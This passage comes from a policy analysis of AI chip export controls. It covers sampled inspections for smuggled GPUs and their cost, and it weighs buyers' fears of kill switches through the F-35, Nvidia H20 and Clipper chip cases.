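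BIS has no authority to enter a building in another country, so every visit requires the host government's consent. Singapore's police were willing to help. In China, needing consent makes a surprise inspection very unlikely, and smugglers' customers there will not declare their sites. Inspection is therefore most useful in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, before smugglers move the chips to China.

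### How many chips to look at

An inspector can check for missing chips by sampling. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips but 1 percent, or 100, are missing. According to the sampling formula for altered chips, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. If 1 percent were missing from a site with 50,000 chips, the inspector would still need a sample of only about 300.

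The inspector should draw the numbers from the registry, not the racks, for the same reason as with the missiles, and should do so on arrival. If the operator knew the list a week earlier, it could bring back just those 300 chips.

Small leaks are much harder to find. If only ten of the 10,000 chips are missing, the same sample has about a 26 percent chance of including one. CNAS (2023) called for enforcement that would limit smuggling into China to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Suppose 200 chips in total were missing across 500 sites with 10,000 chips each. Sampling 300 chips at every site would find about six of them, and investigators could easily mistake these discrepancies for clerical errors.

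### A cost estimate

The yearly cost is the number of sites, times the yearly visits per site, times the cost per visit. Most inputs are guesses, so the table gives a low and a high value for each.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips outside the United States | 5 million | 10 million | Assumption: about a quarter or half of an estimated 20.2 million worldwide |
| Chips per site | 10,000 | 5,000 | Assumption |
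| Sites | 500 | 2,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Visits per site each year | 1 | 4 | Golden Sentry's annual and quarterly schedules |
| Inspectors' time and travel, per visit | $15,000 | $80,000 | Assumption |
| Opening and resealing servers, per visit | $27,000 | $122,000 | Assumption: $100 or $500 per server |
| Downtime, per visit | $4,000 | $240,000 | Assumption: $2 per chip per hour |
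| Protecting trade secrets, per visit | $5,000 | $40,000 | Assumption |
| **Total per visit** | **$51,000** | **$482,000** | |
| **Total per year** | **$25.5 million** | **$3.9 billion** | |

The low figure for inspectors assumes two people for five days at $1,000 a day each, plus $5,000 for travel. The high figure assumes four people for ten days at $1,500, plus $20,000. If an inspector works 200 days a year, the low case needs 25 inspectors and the high case needs 1,600.

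The inspectors themselves would cost $7.5 million a year in the low case and $640 million in the high case. The high figure is well above the entire budget the administration has requested for BIS, so quarterly visits to every site are unrealistic without new funding. Chip owners could afford them more easily. rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Even the high total comes to about $386 per chip per year, or 1.5 percent of that price, so a fee on each exported chip could pay for a great deal of inspection.

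The operator bears most of the expense. With eight GPUs to a server, 300 randomly chosen chips will be spread over about 270 of the 1,250 servers at a 10,000-chip site. The low case assumes each of these servers is off for an hour. The high case assumes a 5,000-chip site stops work for a full day, which could happen if all the chips were training one model and the operator could not work around the missing servers.

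Larger units make this worse. If the 10,000 chips were in 72-GPU racks, a random sample of 300 would be spread across about 123 of the 139 racks. The inspectors could instead check every chip in a few racks, but an operator who had emptied one rack would then have a good chance of escaping detection.

Opening a tamper-responding enclosure could cost far more than the table allows for. If each chip had its own enclosure and opening it ruined the chip, inspecting a sample of 300 would destroy $7.5 million worth of chips per visit. Manufacturers should therefore put a serial number on the outside of the enclosure, along with a seal that an inspector can check without opening it. If inspectors never had to open servers or stop work, the yearly total would fall to $10 million in the low case and $960 million in the high one.

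The money for protecting trade secrets would pay for escorts, lawyers and covers over equipment that the inspectors don't need to see. Counting chips requires no access to models or customers' data, so the operator can reasonably insist that inspectors bring no devices with a network connection and that someone review their photographs before the inspectors leave. But the operator should not be able to choose which halls they enter.

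### Video calls and mailed-in chips

An inspector could also direct someone at the site over a video call. Checking 300 serial numbers at two minutes each would take ten hours, so one inspector could finish in two days for perhaps $2,000. Checking 500 sites once a year would cost about $1 million in inspectors' time, though technicians would still have to open servers that had no outside label.

Video is easier to fake, however. Avellar warns about staged scenes and AI-generated video. Low-tech fraud could work just as well, since a smuggler could copy the missing chips' labels onto other hardware or film the real chips in China. The inspector can make this harder by choosing the route through the building and asking for unexpected camera angles. Having the chip sign a timed challenge during the call would be better still, but then the signature would provide most of the proof, not the video.

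If chips are mailed to a laboratory, it can examine the processors themselves for tampering, which nobody can do properly on a video call. But a parcel from Kuala Lumpur does not prove that the chip was there last week, because a smuggler could retrieve it from China and post it from Malaysia. A short deadline would make this harder. Mailing many chips is also expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, sending away 300 chips for three weeks would lose about $300,000 in computing time. Mailing makes most sense for a handful of chips that inspectors suspect someone has altered.

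CSET prefers physical inspections, which is right for a suspicious site, but a video call could be a reasonable first step for a low-risk customer, such as a large bank with a single small cluster.

### Where to send the inspectors

Avellar and AI Frontiers both recommend using location signals to decide where to send scarce inspectors. Suppose BIS can visit 100 of 500 sites a year, and the operators of ten sites have diverted chips. Random visits would reach two of the ten on average. If location checks flagged eight of the ten, along with 40 sites with honest operators but poor connections, BIS could visit all 48 and choose the other 52 at random. It would then reach about eight of the ten.

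The 52 random visits would probably find nothing in this example, but they are necessary in case some operators have learned to forge their replies.

Seals shorten the on-site part of an inspection. If an inspector has sealed a rack and recorded its contents, the next inspector can check the seal in a minute or two instead of looking for every chip inside. If the seal is broken, the inspector has to count all the chips in that rack. Inspectors have to control the supply of seals, and technicians will need a way to report repairs.

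Data centers with no outside network connection cannot send location signals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that they could use the Chip Security Act's audit option instead. Visits are the main check on these sites, so inspectors should visit them more often.

### Possession and use

Golden Sentry is much better at confirming that a buyer has a weapon than at finding out how the buyer uses it. In GAO's *Northern Triangle*, a 2022 report on equipment for El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, defense officials said that their checks cover custody and physical security. The visits "do not include observation of the recipient's operational use", a Pentagon official explained, according to The Washington Times (2022). The Pentagon relied mainly on others to report misuse, and it did not always follow up on those reports. The *Miami Herald* had reported that Honduran military police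 used American-made rifles on protesters. The Pentagon supplies rifles to Honduras, but it did not answer GAO's questions about whether it had looked into the *Herald*'s report.

This problem is worse for AI chips, because people can use them from another country. Four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data to use on 300 rented servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. An inspector checking serial numbers would have found every chip in place. The rental contracts and customer records would have been more informative.

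A treaty would require still more. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work, including in hidden data centers. Counting chips helps mainly with the second. A large shortfall suggests there may be a hidden site, but a full count doesn't show how the chips were used or whether the operator bought others that never entered the registry.

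Inspectors can gather some evidence of use on site. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing a data center does from its electricity consumption. Ten thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips can draw up to 12 megawatts, excluding cooling, so if the meter has averaged 2 megawatts for months, most of the chips have been idle or absent. A high reading is less informative, because training a forbidden model can use about as much power as permitted work. Inspectors can also question the technicians separately about who uses the machines, though this helps only if at least one is willing to talk.

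## Foreign buyers' fear of kill switches in weapons and chips

Registries and inspections reassure the seller, but buyers worry that the seller could turn the equipment off or use it against them. Foreign governments and newspapers have raised this fear about the F-35 fighter and Nvidia's H20 chip. Nobody has publicly shown that either contains a kill switch, whereas Crypto AG's machines are known to have been rigged. The 1993 Clipper chip did have an access mechanism, which the US government announced openly, and customers still refused to buy the chip.

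### The F-35 dispute

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, and twenty countries have joined the program. In early March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold to its allies.

Officials quickly denied rumors that the F-35 could be disabled with a kill switch. Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said there was no indication that this was possible, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The Swiss defense department went further and said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. Lockheed Martin responded to the rumors by pointing to both statements. On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program declared,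 "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense (2025).

These statements are less independent than they look, because the manufacturer was citing its customers, who probably learned most of what they know about the software from the manufacturer. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) notes that the core source code remains under American control. The outlet has an interest in discouraging such purchases, but TWZ also describes a program in which American companies keep the key technical data.

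The denial is still probably true. A hidden switch would be a serious danger to the United States, since an enemy who found it might be able to ground American F-35s too. TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch in any country's aircraft and argued that Washington does not need one.

### How a supplier can ground a fleet without a switch

An F-35 needs constant support. Many of its electronic units are sealed for export control reasons, so a foreign air force has to send them to designated facilities for repair. The stealth coating requires special equipment. A computer network called ALIS manages spare parts and maintenance and loads the data for each mission. A successor called ODIN is gradually replacing it.

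That mission data describes enemy radars and air defenses, and the aircraft uses it to plan a route where they are unlikely to detect it. Foreign customers pay for an American center that prepares and tests the data, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and Washington definitively refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

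If a country with 40 F-35s lost all this support, and each month 5 percent of the jets still flying were grounded for lack of a part, about 29 would be flying after six months and 22 after a year. Taking parts from grounded jets would slow the decline, but the remaining aircraft would have increasingly outdated information about enemy radars.

Withholding support takes effect more slowly than a kill switch, so the buyer has time to negotiate or to use the aircraft. It is also easier to disguise. Even the US military is short of F-35 parts, so a customer might not know whether a late shipment was a political signal or an ordinary delay.

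Israel is the only operator that has negotiated away much of this dependence. It can operate its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself. But it still needs spare parts from abroad, and the Air Force lists it among the countries that fund the American mission data center. The United States can therefore grant a buyer more independence, but Britain's experience shows that even a very close ally may not get it.

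In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, told a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone" (TWZ's translation). The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify this. Even if it is true, modified software would not provide spare parts or fresh intelligence about Russian radars.

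Suppliers of other equipment can act much faster. Ukrainian forces reported in October 2026 that their Starshield satellite terminals no longer worked above about 160 kilometers per hour, which disrupted fast drones. Marinero, in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the system, as saying that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits. Reports differed on who had ordered this limit. A drone that depends on such a link can suddenly lose much of its value, even if its own hardware has no hidden function.

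### What the F-35's buyers have done

Canada has hesitated the longest. It agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s, and Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review in March 2025. By October 2026 Canada was still committed to only 16 (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*). It received its first two that month, but the review of the full order continues (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*). Saab of Sweden is offering to build its Gripen fighter in Canada with local firms (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). The Gripen would reduce Canada's dependence on Washington but not end it, because the aircraft has an American engine.

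Carney and Portugal's defense minister both raised doubts about the F-35 in March 2025, but Gizmodo noted that neither mentioned a kill switch. They were worried about relations with the United States more generally.

Switzerland now expects to receive about 30 F-35As instead of 36. CSIS includes Switzerland among the allies whose second thoughts show that restrictive terms can drive buyers away, though it also gives cost as one of several reasons. Later evidence points mainly to cost. Keeping all 36 would require another 1.1 billion francs, and *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) attributes the cut to inflation and contract problems. *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the lower house of parliament refused to halt the purchase in September 2026.

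Germany may even buy more F-35s now that its joint European fighter project with France has collapsed, according to Sprenger (2026), *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*.

The clearest example of the supplier using its leverage came in 2019, when the United States and other partners expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defense missiles. Turkey never received jets it had already paid for. It has since flown a stealth fighter of its own design. But it has also kept negotiating to return, and in July 2026 President Trump suggested lifting the ban on sales, according to *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?* (McIntyre, 2026).

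### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a reduced-performance AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On July 31, 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting material. Such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

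The regulator linked its suspicions to the debate in Washington. In a statement quoted by TRT World, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement included no technical evidence that the H20 contained such functions.

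Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The regulator's reasoning was weak, because a proposal to require a feature suggests that the chips do not already have it. But the claim that the technology was mature was partly right. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software used the GPUs' confidential computing functions, which the H20 also supports, so the H20 probably already had some of the hardware for a location check when the regulator asked. That hardware does not amount to a backdoor, because the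 functions were documented and the customer had to install the software.

Nvidia's position has also become harder to maintain. In the blog post, Nvidia distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls. It has since announced that foreign neoclouds will have to install Fleet Intelligence, which leaves them little control over whether Nvidia monitors their chips.

### What China has bought since

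The best evidence of what China did next comes from the H200, a more powerful chip that the United States had previously banned from China. President Trump agreed in late 2025 to allow sales to approved customers, and the United States has since approved ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then became the main obstacle to sales.

In August 2026 the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

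On November 17, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies still want American chips. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Orders of this size suggest that these companies are not seriously afraid of hidden switches.

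The Chinese government's motives are less clear. AsiaOne attributes the restrictions to reluctance to depend on American technology. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should favor Chinese processors for running the models. This guidance fits a fear of being cut off, because losing chips during training delays a model, while losing the chips that run it shuts down a service. It fits industrial policy equally well, since running models is a large market in which less advanced Chinese chips can compete. Fear of backdoors may have strengthened the case for restricting imports, but it does not explain the policy on its own.

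### The Clipper chip

The NSA's Clipper chip gave the US government access to encrypted communications through key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of a secret key and releases it under stated conditions.

Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of this key into two parts and planned to give one to each of two federal agencies, so that neither could use the key alone. Phones with the chip encrypted each call with a temporary key. They also sent a coded block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authorization could record the call, obtain both parts of the permanent key, use them to recover the temporary key, and decrypt the conversation.

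Opponents objected that the stored keys would attract thieves and that users had to trust the government not to abuse the keys. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not examine it properly. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in the access mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support for it disappeared.

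The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Nvidia both cite the Clipper chip as a warning against controls on AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that Clipper failed but argues that location checks are different because they need only a software update, cannot read the user's data, and would be run by companies under a public law.

The point about data is the strongest of these. Phone users want above all to keep their conversations private, and Clipper compromised that privacy. Knowing that a data center is within 50 miles of Kuala Lumpur reveals far less. Openness is a weaker distinction, because the government also announced Clipper's access mechanism, and customers who knew about it chose not to buy.

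### Whether governance features drive buyers to rivals

CSIS makes the commercial case against governance features. It argues that foreign buyers would see even a limited feature as a means of American control. Some would care enough to change what they buy, and rival suppliers would be ready to serve them. The United States would then lose sales and influence, because it cannot govern chips that other countries make. Each step in this argument needs separate support, since buyers can dislike a feature and still have good reasons to accept it.

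There is strong evidence that buyers will be suspicious. China summoned Nvidia over a feature that was still only a proposal, and Europeans worried about an F-35 kill switch that probably does not exist. But these examples also weaken the argument against building governance features into chips. If buyers are suspicious of chips without these features, leaving the features out will not restore their trust. A narrow, published feature at least gives them something definite to examine.

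Chip features that start with a narrow function may later be expanded. The original Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees as a path to kill switches. The bill's later disclaimer does not rule out kill switches, and Representative Foster's planned licensing bill gives foreign buyers another reason to worry.

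There is much less evidence that suspicion changes what countries buy. Canada is the best example, but it has not cancelled its F-35 order or chosen another aircraft. In 2019, two F-35 partners threatened to leave the program over earlier problems but stayed (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*). China turned away hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was already trying to replace American technology.

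Whether buyers leave seems to depend mostly on their alternatives. Clipper's customers could use other encryption products or do without, so they lost little by rejecting it. The F-35 is much harder to replace. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. He also pointed out that a country relying on American satellites, targeting and munitions would still depend on the United States after changing its fighter.

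AI chips are currently closer to the F-35 than to Clipper, because buyers lack a good alternative. Chinese processors cannot yet match some of the H200's capabilities, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China cannot make enough chips to meet world demand. CSIS expects firms in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from distrust of American chips, but it names no product that could replace Nvidia's. The American advantage may not last, and if a regulator adds an unpopular feature now, buyers will probably remember it when a good alternative appears.

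Supporters also argue that verification could increase exports. If the United States cannot tell where chips go, it has to choose between tolerating smuggling and blocking sales to whole regions. With reliable checks, it could allow more sales to countries such as Malaysia. The F-35 partly supports this argument, because the United States might not have exported a stealth aircraft so widely without tight controls on its technology.

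The argument works only where American restrictions are what limit sales. It would not have helped with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which were awaiting approval from Beijing rather than Washington. Buyers elsewhere would also want assurance that the extra licenses were coming. According to CSIS, the original bill let the commerce secretary recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies complied, but did not guarantee any changes.

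After delivery, an AI chip depends much less on its supplier than an F-35 does. An H200 in Shanghai can keep computing with its existing software even if Nvidia never sends another update. A location check would not change that, but a monthly license would make the chip dependent on its supplier and give that supplier faster leverage than arms suppliers have over most fighter fleets. The case against governance features is therefore strongest for functions that can stop a chip and weakest for checks that only report its location.

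### Ways to reassure a buyer

| Measure | What it offers the buyer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Experts can check what the declared feature should do | The delivered chip may differ |
| Buyer's own inspection | Samples can be compared with the design | Hidden functions elsewhere, and later firmware changes |
| Shared control of keys | One government cannot withhold a license alone | Several governments can act together |
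| Legal ban on disabling functions | The seller faces penalties for adding one | A later law can change the rule, and supplies can still stop |

An open design and inspection work best together, and they work mainly for a small, separate security chip. The buyer should also be able to examine each firmware update before installing it, because the seller could otherwise pass every inspection and add a shutdown function later.

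The F-35 program offers most of its foreign customers little access of this kind. A chip company could offer more at little cost by letting a buyer's engineers examine the security chip in their own laboratory.

Shared keys matter only for features that can restrict a chip, such as the licenses in the FlexHEG proposal. Suppose five governments, including the buyer's, each hold a key, and a license needs signatures from any three. If Washington refused to sign, the other four could still provide three signatures, so it would have to persuade two of them to refuse as well to stop the chips. Requiring all five signatures would make a license harder to forge, but it would also let any one government stop the chips.

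Who holds the keys matters as much as how many holders there are. Clipper split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, so the split did little to reassure foreigners who distrusted it. For AI chips, governments that the buyer trusts and that could withstand US pressure would have to hold at least some of the keys. That could make the system less useful for export control, since those governments might continue to license chips that the US wanted to stop.

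A legal ban is the cheapest measure. To be convincing, it should forbid both companies and officials from adding a remote kill switch, not just clarify that a particular law doesn't require one. The ban would give Canadian or Dutch buyers some protection, because an American company that broke it would risk prosecution or lawsuits. But Chinese buyers would have little reason to believe that it bound American intelligence agencies.

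None of these measures prevents a supplier from withholding support or future sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans overreacted to the brief shutoff, and that it was a hasty response to an alleged way around the models' safeguards, not an attempt at coercion. Reiners may be right about the motive, but the order showed how quickly existing export law can end access to a service, and a ban on kill switches in chips would not have prevented the shutoff.

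Reiners recommends that Washington guarantee its allies access to American AI technology. The EU's most senior digital official asked for such guarantees in 2026 and did not get them. A written guarantee of updates, repairs and future chips would probably be worth more to an ally than another technical inspection, particularly if it let the ally keep its own stock of spares. Such a guarantee would do much less for sales to China. If Beijing mainly wants to build its own chip industry, even complete proof that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoor will not persuade it to import them freely.
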